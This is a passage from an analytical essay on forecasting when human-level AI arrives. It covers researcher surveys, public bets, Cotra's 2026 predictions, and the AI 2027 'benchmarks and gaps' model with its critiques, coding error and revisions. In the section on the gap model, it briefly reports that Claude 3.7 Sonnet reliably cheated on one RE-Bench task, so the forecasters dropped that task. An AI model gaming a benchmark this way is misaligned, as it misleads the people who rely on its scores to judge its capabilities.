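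The combined forecasts fit that last explanation in 2016 but not in 2019. In 2016 the median forecast was 43 years for the slowest milestone, proving publishable theorems, and 45 years for human-level AI. By 2019, in Zhang and colleagues' figures, the theorem date had come forward by 12 years, to 2044, and no other milestone was later, but human-level AI was still at 2060. If the slowest milestone had been setting the date for human-level AI, something not on the list must have been setting it by 2019.

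A second question gives better evidence that many respondents were not counting. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, rather than when machines would beat people at every *task*. These are nearly the same event, but in 2016 the even-chance forecast was 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations. The occupations group had first put dates on four jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher. Thinking through these examples may have lengthened their estimates, as listing gifts lengthened people's estimates of their shopping time. There are other possible explanations, since only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

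Even small changes in wording affect forecasts. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a Top 40 song gave a median answer of ten years. When the question was how likely this was within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

### The later surveys

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. ChatGPT had come out since the previous survey, which took place in the summer of 2022.

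| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI | What the machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people |
| 2019 | 2060 | Over 90% of paid tasks, better than the median worker |
| 2022 | 2060 | As in 2016 |
| 2023 | 2047 | As in 2016 |
| 2026 (a different panel) | 2050 | Over 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk job, at the level of a top-tenth professional |

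(The 2016 figure is the original one, which Zhang and colleagues' method turns into 2058.)

The dates for the milestones and the goal moved separately again, but this time the goal's date moved more. Between 2022 and 2023 the date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 milestones moved one year earlier on average. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also compared 18 of the milestones with their 2016 dates and found that 15 had moved later. Over the same seven years the date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, which is hard to explain if researchers were forecasting it by adding up the items.

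They may have been extrapolating instead. In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 they estimated when asked directly about tasks and far from the 93 they estimated for occupations. ChatGPT may also have impressed them.

The 2023 forecasts for mathematics already look much too late. Researchers predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them.

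Replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 wave would be out soon. The 2026 row in the table comes from a different project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers, as well as "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The standard is demanding, so the three-year difference from the 2023 result doesn't mean experts have become more pessimistic.

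The panel's short-range forecasts proved too slow almost immediately. When the survey opened on April 20, the best time horizon on METR's software tests was 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts didn't expect eight hours until 2030. If this measure doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's 50% horizons have, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

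The evidence that people with short timelines understand AI better is weak. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, though not significantly so. This is much like Zhang and colleagues' null result, since how well people predicted the next year's test scores had little to do with when they expected human-level AI.

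### A bet conceded three years early

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, and somebody else decides years later whether a vague milestone has been reached. Bets at least make people agree on the criteria beforehand, which leaves less room for the AI effect.

In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that talk of imminent human-level AI was overblown. They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

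- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge;
- a training run using more than 10^30 operations, or hardware worth $1 billion;
- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator;
- a score above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test;
- a gold medal at the IMO;
- a robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed;
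- a Tesla that drives itself with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They also offered a version that ran to 2030, at 3:1 odds in their favour. Some people accepted, and Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. He hadn't yet lost, but he thought he very likely would.

He turned out to be right. Reasoning models passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and models won gold at the 2025 IMO, as Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI. On a strict reading, the medal might not count, because the offer referred to a separate "IMO Grand Challenge" with its own rules. Both successes were in mathematics and owed a lot to the same reasoning training, so they are closer to one surprise than two. The dishwashing robot didn't arrive in time.

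Barnett and Besiroglu had chosen the seven items as signs that human-level AI was near. Two have happened or nearly happened, and people still disagree about whether human-level AI is near. The bet was a good test of how well they judged the pace of progress, but the other side learns less about human-level AI from losing it than both sides probably expected.

### Eight tasks out of ten

At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on a bet with a much higher threshold. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

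1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging obituaries, of *New York Times* quality, with nothing made up.
4. Master the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
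7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges with broad discretion decides the outcome, and it may count a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, partly so that the bet wouldn't depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

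At those odds, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even. If the ten tasks were independent, that would require about an 89% chance on each. In early 2025, 54 predictions in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an average chance of only 17%, equivalent to 60% on each task under the same assumption. Marcus and Brundage warn that the odds show Brundage's confidence and can't be used to infer Marcus's. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the outcome affects only the choice of charity.

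A year into the bet, AI had done few of the tasks. Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. Taylor scored this prediction as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not any four of the ten.

The bet has a year to run. Progress in 2026 has helped Brundage most on code and proofs. Coding agents now build whole applications, and AI's new mathematical results include proofs that software has checked. Brundage can still win if AI fails both literary tasks, but only if it passes the other eight. These include writing obituaries and legal briefs without inventing anything, and fabrication is one of the more persistent gaps. The video game task could also be difficult, since models have struggled to learn from experience in unfamiliar games.

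The two fixed the criteria in advance but have since had to revise some of them. They clarified the standard for obituaries, and they narrowed the proof task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. An AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers that come from different areas of mathematics and rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. The judges will still have to interpret the term "Pulitzer-caliber".

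### Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra named two tasks in each of five areas, an easier one with about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) has Cotra's scores as of August 13:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | August verdict | Harder task (20%) | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Met | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not met |
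| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably met | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Met in spirit |

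Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, an overall impression that the table supports only loosely. The January probabilities imply that five of the ten tasks would be met by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they arrived evenly. Cotra judged that three or four had been met, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts. Some people disputed that one because they doubted that AI could explain its proofs well enough to write a paper. So progress was between on schedule and a third ahead.

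Cotra's numerical forecast for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is firmer evidence. The best score in January was 154, and Cotra expected it to rise 15 points to 169 by the end of December. By early November, with seven weeks left, it had risen 20 points to 174. That is roughly 55% faster than forecast, although Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index that month, so the scores are not perfectly comparable.

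A year earlier Cotra had made the opposite mistake, with forecasts for 2025 that were too high on nearly every benchmark. Cotra also expected annual revenue at the leading companies to reach only about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. In January 2026 several people whose views Cotra respects thought the new predictions were somewhat too bullish. An experienced forecaster looking only a year ahead was too optimistic about benchmarks one year and too pessimistic the next, which is a reason to doubt anyone's estimate of the pace of progress over the next twenty years.

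Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, whose verdicts sometimes differed. For example, Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a child's party somewhere without anyone documenting it, and Sol did not. Cotra agreed with Sol but marked the item as unclear, because an agent might manage the party if somebody spent more effort and money than a child's party would justify.

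Cotra was reluctant to raise the probability of more extreme outcomes, such as the near-complete automation of AI research, just because AI was completing these tasks earlier than expected. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make tasks easier for AI. An IMO problem, for example, has a precise question and a marking scheme, while organising a wedding requires reliability and judgment that Cotra thinks AI agents still lack.

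If the two kinds of work progress at different speeds, early successes on one may not change the final date. In the earlier example, where three gaps shared a cause and a fourth had its own, closing the three early did not shorten the wait for the fourth.

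## A forecast built from gaps: the AI 2027 model

Surveys and bets give dates for separate abilities but don't show how those dates combine. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters listed what AI still lacked, estimated how many months each gap would take to close, and added up the estimates. They published their numbers and code, so critics could check each step.

The gap model was a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how an AI company might automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence within about a year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. That date did not come from the gap model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, co-author Eli Lifland said that 2027 was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The timelines forecast came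 late and mainly explained the team's reasoning, and moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. Whether the scenario comes true therefore does not by itself show whether the gap model was right.

### The target and the starting line

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) forecasts when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI agent that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for every human research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing budget. This is much narrower than human-level AI because it includes writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

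Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, who was then at Harvard and a part-time intern at METR, built two models. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a level they judged sufficient for a superhuman coder. Lifland put more weight on the other, called "benchmarks and gaps", because it dealt with the gaps explicitly.

That model starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research-engineering tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks. They dropped one because models could succeed at it by luck, and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the top score. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what the best human would average in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted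 to past scores reached that level in 2026. Lifland's 80% range for saturation ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

### Seven gaps

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do short, tidy tasks with an automatic score. To get from there to a superhuman coder, the forecasters listed six named gaps and one for everything else. Two professional forecasters from the group FutureSearch estimated the same gaps. These are the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

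| Gap | What the AI must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month, with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Complex codebases | Changes to files totalling over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Missing feedback | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
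| Specialisation | The exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list left out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Each row's milestone includes all the earlier ones. To close the feedback gap, for example, an AI must handle month-long projects in huge codebases without tests. Each figure is the extra wait after the previous milestone, so the figures can be added. This addresses one weakness of the counting argument, because a gap that mostly closes along with an earlier one gets a small number. Lifland gave parallel projects only 1.4 months because an AI that could already do very long projects would have most of the necessary skills.

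The AI 2027 model measures gaps in months of ordinary progress, so scaling can close them without a separate insight for each.

The time-horizon gap had the best supporting data. Lifland's median guess was that an AI saturating RE-Bench would have an 80% horizon of a little under three hours. The milestone required about 90 hours, which is five doublings more. At about three months each, those doublings would take 15 months. The simulation, which also allowed the doublings to speed up or slow down, gave a median of 18 months.

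The other estimates needed more guesswork. For missing feedback, Lifland started from how much worse models do on RE-Bench when they can't try repeatedly and keep the best score. He guessed that making up this loss would take one to 18 months. He multiplied that by two to ten because real work can offer much less feedback, and then by 10–50% because closing the earlier gaps would already have solved most of the problem. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the three ranges, which gave 0.8 to 45 months. He based the estimate for specialisation on his sense that it was a little harder than parallel projects.

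The forecasters agreed most where they had a trend to work from. Their highest and lowest medians differ by a factor of 1.4 for the time-horizon gap and by a factor of six for missing feedback. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called missing feedback the biggest crux. Schwarz argued that if a task takes people six months, a company may need about that long to produce training examples or check an AI's answers, which would limit how fast it can train an AI for such tasks. FutureSearch also doubted that experience with small codebases is a good guide to large ones. It expected the price of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while Lifland and Jurkovic had relied on estimates of fiftyfold or more.

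### Adding up uncertain gaps

The bottom row of the table adds up the medians. It isn't the forecast, because such a sum can be too short, as it was in the four-insight example. Lifland and Jurkovic gave most gaps a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical in ratios. If a gap has a median of three months and a one in ten chance of taking more than 18 months, it also has a one in ten chance of taking less than half a month. The slow outcome adds at least 15 months to the median and the fast one saves at most three, so a few very slow gaps add more time than several fast ones save.

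How much this matters depends on how correlated the gaps are. If Lifland's seven gaps were perfectly correlated, they would all reach their medians together, and the median total would be exactly the simple sum, 42.5 months. If they were independent, at least one would usually turn out very long, and the median total would be much higher. The forecasters assumed a correlation of 0.7, reasoning that if one capability proves hard to reach, the others probably will too. Treating all seven gaps as lognormal with that correlation gives a median of roughly 52 months, ten more than the simple sum. The mean is about 135 months because some of the ranges are very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the time-horizon gap alone ran from two months to 12 years.

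This correlation is a weaker link than the shared causes that let several of Russell's and Brooks's items close at once. It makes the gaps likely to be long or short together, but AI still has to cross them one after another.

Lifland set aside 13% of his 42.5 months for gaps that nobody had named. Jurkovic set aside 9% and FutureSearch 20%. People in the car-fault experiments consistently gave "other" too small a share, and the forecasters' shares also look small for a technology that nobody has built. If unnamed gaps made up half of the total, Lifland's figure for them would rise from 5.5 months to 37, and his total would be 74 months, almost the same as FutureSearch's. Part of FutureSearch's allowance was for something fairly specific, since Schwarz named communication between agents as the most likely unforeseen difficulty.

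### Months of progress and months on the calendar

A month of progress at the 2024 rate takes less than a month if AI is speeding up research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress happen 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's median was 5.5. The simulation raised the speed gradually as AI crossed the gaps. It also treated half of all progress as coming from computing power, which a better coder does not speed up.

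Suppose *m₀* is the speed-up today, *m₁* is the speed-up from a superhuman coder, and *x* is the fraction of the distance covered. The forecasters intended

speed-up = 1 + (m₀ − 1) × [(m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1)]^x

but their code calculated

speed-up = m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^x

The intended and coded formulas agree at the start and the end but differ in between. With *m₀* = 1.1 and *m₁* = 8.5, the intended speed-up halfway is 1.87 and the coded one is 3.06. In a simplified example, 42.5 months of progress would take about 28 calendar months under the intended formula and 22 under the coded one. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025 that the mistake made the median in the full simulation about nine months too early.

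After smaller adjustments, such as one for companies having better models than they release, Lifland's version gave a median of December 2028 for the first superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was in 2027 and FutureSearch's was in January 2032. Each forecaster then allowed for factors outside the model, such as wars and regulation, which moved the medians to 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and late 2033 for FutureSearch.

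### Objections and replies

An early reviewer saw no particular reason to accept this set of gaps, and pointed out that it omitted the most widely discussed one, coming up with new ideas. The team replied that a superhuman coder doesn't much need that skill, and that AI already had some of it. The reply is reasonable for this target, because the definition of a superhuman coder leaves research ideas to people, but a forecast of human-level AI would have to include that skill.

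The same reviewer objected that lists like this had a poor record, since new gaps keep turning up when the old ones close. The team partly conceded this, citing chess as a warning, but thought people could usually see that earlier benchmarks were nowhere near the real goal. RE-Bench resembles the work of an AI company far more than chess resembles thinking in general. But Lifland echoed the usual complaint about such lists in the forecast itself, admitting that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he expected.

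The longest critique came in mid-2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through the code. It made several separate points:

- The forecasters had assumed that RE-Bench scores would level off at about 2.0. When titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve suggested that scores had nearly levelled off already. With a ceiling of 1.4, they would never reach 1.5.
- The simulation did not use the curve anyway. It drew the saturation date from ranges that the forecasters typed in, which differed a lot from the curve's result. Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges.
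- In some runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then however short it was at the start.
- Lifland's original median was about four years later with the AI speed-up switched off.
- The gaps concerned a technology that did not exist yet, so nobody had a good way to check their sizes.

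Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes and agreed to fix much of the write-up. They denied that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, though Lifland later thought that changes prompted by it might move their median significantly. Titotal also objected that so many loosely supported parameters made it easy to get whatever answer the modeler wanted. They defended the model's complexity, saying that a forecaster should make a best guess about every factor that matters.

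Titotal is right that much of the apparent precision was guesswork, but only the last of the five points concerns the list of later gaps. The problem of infinite horizons affects the time-horizon gap. It mattered far more in the simpler model, which took the horizon trend and added only a few months for cost and speed. The largest effect came from the AI speed-up, which a forecaster could add to any method.

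### Where the revisions fell

The revisions support the same diagnosis. In May 2025 Lifland updated the model, and his median moved 15 months later, from December 2028 to March 2030. He estimated the effect of each change separately, so the effects don't add up exactly:

| Change in May 2025 | Effect on the median | Part of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for diminishing returns to research | 8 months later | AI speed-up |
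| New forecast of research staff | 4 months later | Inputs to progress |
| New forecast of computing power | 2 months later | Inputs to progress |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | 2 months later | Inputs to progress |
| A larger share for software | 3 months earlier | Inputs to progress |
| New odds that horizon doublings get faster | 1 month earlier | Time-horizon gap |
| Uncertainty about how much faster they get | 1 month later | Time-horizon gap |

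The two changes that affected a gap cancelled out. The other six gaps kept their sizes, and Lifland added no new ones.

The list contained at least one definite mistake. In December 2025 Lifland found that he had reasoned badly about cost and speed, partly by confusing a cheaper agent with the number of copies a company could run. His two sources of data, used correctly, would have given about nine and 22 months instead of the 6.9 he used. He had correctly identified the gap, but his faulty arithmetic made it too small and the forecast too early.

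Later that month AI Futures Project replaced both models with a new one, the AI Futures Model, which has no list of gaps. It extends METR's time-horizon trend, measured against a combination of computing power and software efficiency, until AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone, when an AI company could do without its human programmers. The gaps still matter indirectly, because the forecaster has to choose a time horizon for this milestone that is long enough to allow for everything METR's tasks leave out. In the simpler 2025 model, Lifland had chosen ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

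The replacement model's forecast for the superhuman coder was three to five years later than the simpler 2025 model's. About two of the five years at the upper end came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter estimates each added about one year.

Those dates soon moved earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

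In August 2026 the group added two more ways to set the finishing line, because nobody could say what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20, which gives

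5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

or about May 2028. The other method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. With Kokotajlo's parameters, time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. He took some comfort from this, though he had chosen the parameters for all three.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would also choose the experiments, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

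| Lifland's forecast | Method | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Gaps | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Revised gaps | Superhuman coder | March 2030 |
| December 2025 | Time-horizon trend, adjusted by hand | Automated Coder | Mid-2032 |
| November 2026 | Several extrapolations | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last milestone is harder than the Automated Coder but has an earlier date. Lifland's forecasts have swung more since he gave up the list than while he used it, so the list can't be the main reason they are unstable. The difficulty both methods share is estimating how much AI speeds up AI research.

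The newest estimate could also prove wrong. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. He adds that faster AI research is not evidence about whether AI will do as well in fields where data are harder to collect. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, so he mostly disagrees about what follows from them.

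### What can be scored so far

Nobody has announced a superhuman coder, but the median forecasts from April 2025 range from 2027 to 2033, so none has been missed yet. Some of the model's inputs are easier to check. In March 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.5 months and expected the doubling time to fall to roughly three months by the time RE-Bench was saturated. METR's latest figure, about 3.6 months, is between the two.

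Models have not yet closed the time-horizon gap. The best 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, and the milestone requires about 90 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it around October 2027. This date is only a rough guide, because the gap model compares AI with top experts and METR's trend does not. The later gaps can't be scored yet. Each milestone includes the ones before it, and Lifland and Jurkovic noted that no existing benchmark could show when an AI had crossed them.

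People have scored the scenario instead. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. Those figures average benchmark scores, revenue, data centres and other things, most of them unrelated to the seven gaps. The assumption about AI speeding up research is more relevant. Early in 2026 the group estimated the speed-up at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point, but by November Lifland and colleagues thought it was five months ahead of the scenario.

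That reversal also affects the most encouraging claim in favor of allowing for unknowns in a forecast. In April 2025, Lifland manually moved his median from the model's December 2028 to 2030, largely because of unknown unknowns. In December 2025, and again the following August, he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate.

The outcome was still unknown, so he was comparing one forecast with another. Much of what had made the model's date look too early also had nothing to do with gaps missing from its list. The coding error alone accounted for nine months, though adding time for unknown obstacles also gives a forecaster some protection against bugs. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, even December 2028 will have been too late a date for a superhuman coder, and the added time will have made the forecast worse.

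## How much weight current lists deserve

Lifland and his colleagues no longer forecast from a list of gaps. Others still publish such lists, including some people who expect human-level AI within a few years. The lists from 2018 and 2019 described the systems of their day well but were little help in predicting how long the gaps would last. Today's lists could be more useful, because their authors have seen many of the earlier gaps close and have better measurements of those that remain.

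### The lists in use now

In a January 2025 interview, Hassabis of Google DeepMind named several abilities that AI lacked. The table compares them with the state of AI now.

| Missing in January 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mostly closed for problems with checkable answers |
| Hierarchical planning | Partly closed: good on well-defined work, weak on messy projects |
| Long-term memory | Mostly open: models can reread notes but don't learn from being used |
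| Consistent performance across tasks | Open |
| Inventing scientific ideas, as Einstein did with relativity | Partly closed: major results in mathematics, but nothing like relativity |

Immediately after giving this list in January, Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away. According to 80,000 Hours, he had said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024, and by June 2026 he thought it was only a few years away. Between the autumn and January statements, OpenAI published striking results from its early reasoning models. Hassabis still counted reasoning as missing in January, but its rapid improvement may have changed his date, which would mean he was judging the pace of progress rather than the number of gaps.

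Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and about 30 co-authors produced a list with scores in October 2025. They defined AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this standard into ten equally weighted abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) then sorted the remaining gaps by the kind of advance each would need: ordinary incremental research, a "standard breakthrough" about as big as the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" as big as the pretrained transformer.

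| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial test; people average 88.9% | Ordinary research |
| Judging whether a video is physically possible | Best models barely beat chance | Ordinary research |
| Remembering a layout while navigating | GPT-5 scored 59.7%, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o | Ordinary research |
| Making things up | GPT-5 did so on over 30% of hard factual questions, Claude models far less often | Ordinary research |
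| Learning after training ends | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

They expected that closing the gaps would not require a paradigm shift. Khoja, who had also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

That forecast depends on continual learning. A model that scores zero on one of ten equally weighted abilities can't get more than 90% overall. The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a straight line through those two results reaches 95% around September 2028. This is close to Khoja's median, but the score can only reach 95% if the ability stuck at zero starts to improve. An average also makes such a gap look small, since an employee who was excellent at everything else but forgot each day's work overnight would be worth much less than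 90% of an ordinary one.

The sorting has held up fairly well so far. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring and solving unfamiliar environments, and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) found that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts, though this is one experienced user's impression. There has not yet been a breakthrough in continual learning.

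Continual learning and data efficiency appear on more lists than anything else. Kokotajlo takes both seriously, even though he wrote in December 2025 that one claimed limitation after another had been overcome in the previous ten years. He wouldn't be surprised if progress on these two had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he also thought both could be only a few years away, and he wasn't sure that AI needed either one to speed up AI research dramatically.

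Patel argues that the gaps on current lists are the main obstacles because most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. A model can hold some of this knowledge in a long prompt, but Khoja and Hiscott call that a "capability contortion" and consider it impractical over weeks or months. 80,000 Hours lists this problem among the reasons AGI might come later than 2030, but adds that more training and longer prompts could get models far enough without a breakthrough.

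### What a list is evidence of

A positive medical test matters only if people with the disease are more likely to get one than people without it. The same is true of a list of gaps. It is evidence that human-level AI is far off only if people would be less likely to produce that list when human-level AI was near:

odds of "far" after seeing the list = odds before × P(list if far) / P(list if near)

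Suppose "near" means within five years, and a forecaster initially thinks near and far are equally likely. The probabilities below are made up.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if far | Chance of seeing it if near | Resulting chance of "far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts can name ten gaps | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| A gap is open that might well be open even if AI were near | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| A gap is open that would probably have closed by now if AI were near | 90% | 20% | 82% |

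The first row describes the usual situation. AI that is five years short of human level must still lack several important things, and experts whose job is to find problems can name them. Hassabis can therefore list five gaps and predict a short timeline without contradicting himself, although he still needs a reason to expect fast progress.

If an open gap counts as evidence for "far", closing it has to count as evidence for "near". In the second row, the chance that the gap would have closed was 10% in the far case and 40% in the near case, so seeing it closed would raise the chance of "near" from 50% to 80%. A forecaster who treats an open gap as evidence for "far" should be able to say in advance how much its closing would change their mind.

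In April 2025 one critic predicted that AGI would not exist or be imminent at the start of 2030. The critic based this partly on the best models' scores of below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The critic called the test a low bar and said that even a perfect score would show only some progress toward AGI. That view is reasonable, but it means the low scores showed only that AGI hadn't arrived, since systems a few years short of AGI might also fail the test. Seventeen months after the prediction, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the next version of the test.

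Several open gaps don't necessarily add up to strong evidence. If ten independent gaps each favour "far" by 1.5 to 1, as in the second row, the combined odds are 58 to 1. But if one missing idea explains all ten, the odds are still only 1.5 to 1. Anyone who multiplies the odds for continual learning, data efficiency and adapting to a new job may be counting the same problem three times.

### Dating each problem separately

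Some critics think Hassabis's list is hard to reconcile with his dates for AGI. The problems on it are decades old; researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning, for example, in the early 1990s. Most of the new money goes into scaling language models rather than into research on these problems. The critics expect that most forecasters would give a later date for AGI if they had to estimate when continual learning, planning and each of the other problems would be solved.

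They are probably right that listing the gaps leads to a later forecast date, since people who listed their gifts gave longer estimates for their Christmas shopping. This doesn't show that the later date would be more accurate.

The age of a problem is also weaker evidence than it seems. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power available for AI grows about threefold a year. At that rate, the latest year accounts for two thirds of all the computing power ever used on AI, and next year will add twice as much as all previous years combined. A problem open since 1990 has therefore withstood much less effort than its 36 years suggest. The critics can fairly reply that little of this effort went into their problems, but AI's common sense improved while a shrinking share of researchers worked on it.

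Dating items separately can also give forecasts that are too early. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI in February and estimated when it would succeed at the first attempt:

| Task | By the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for a complex economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
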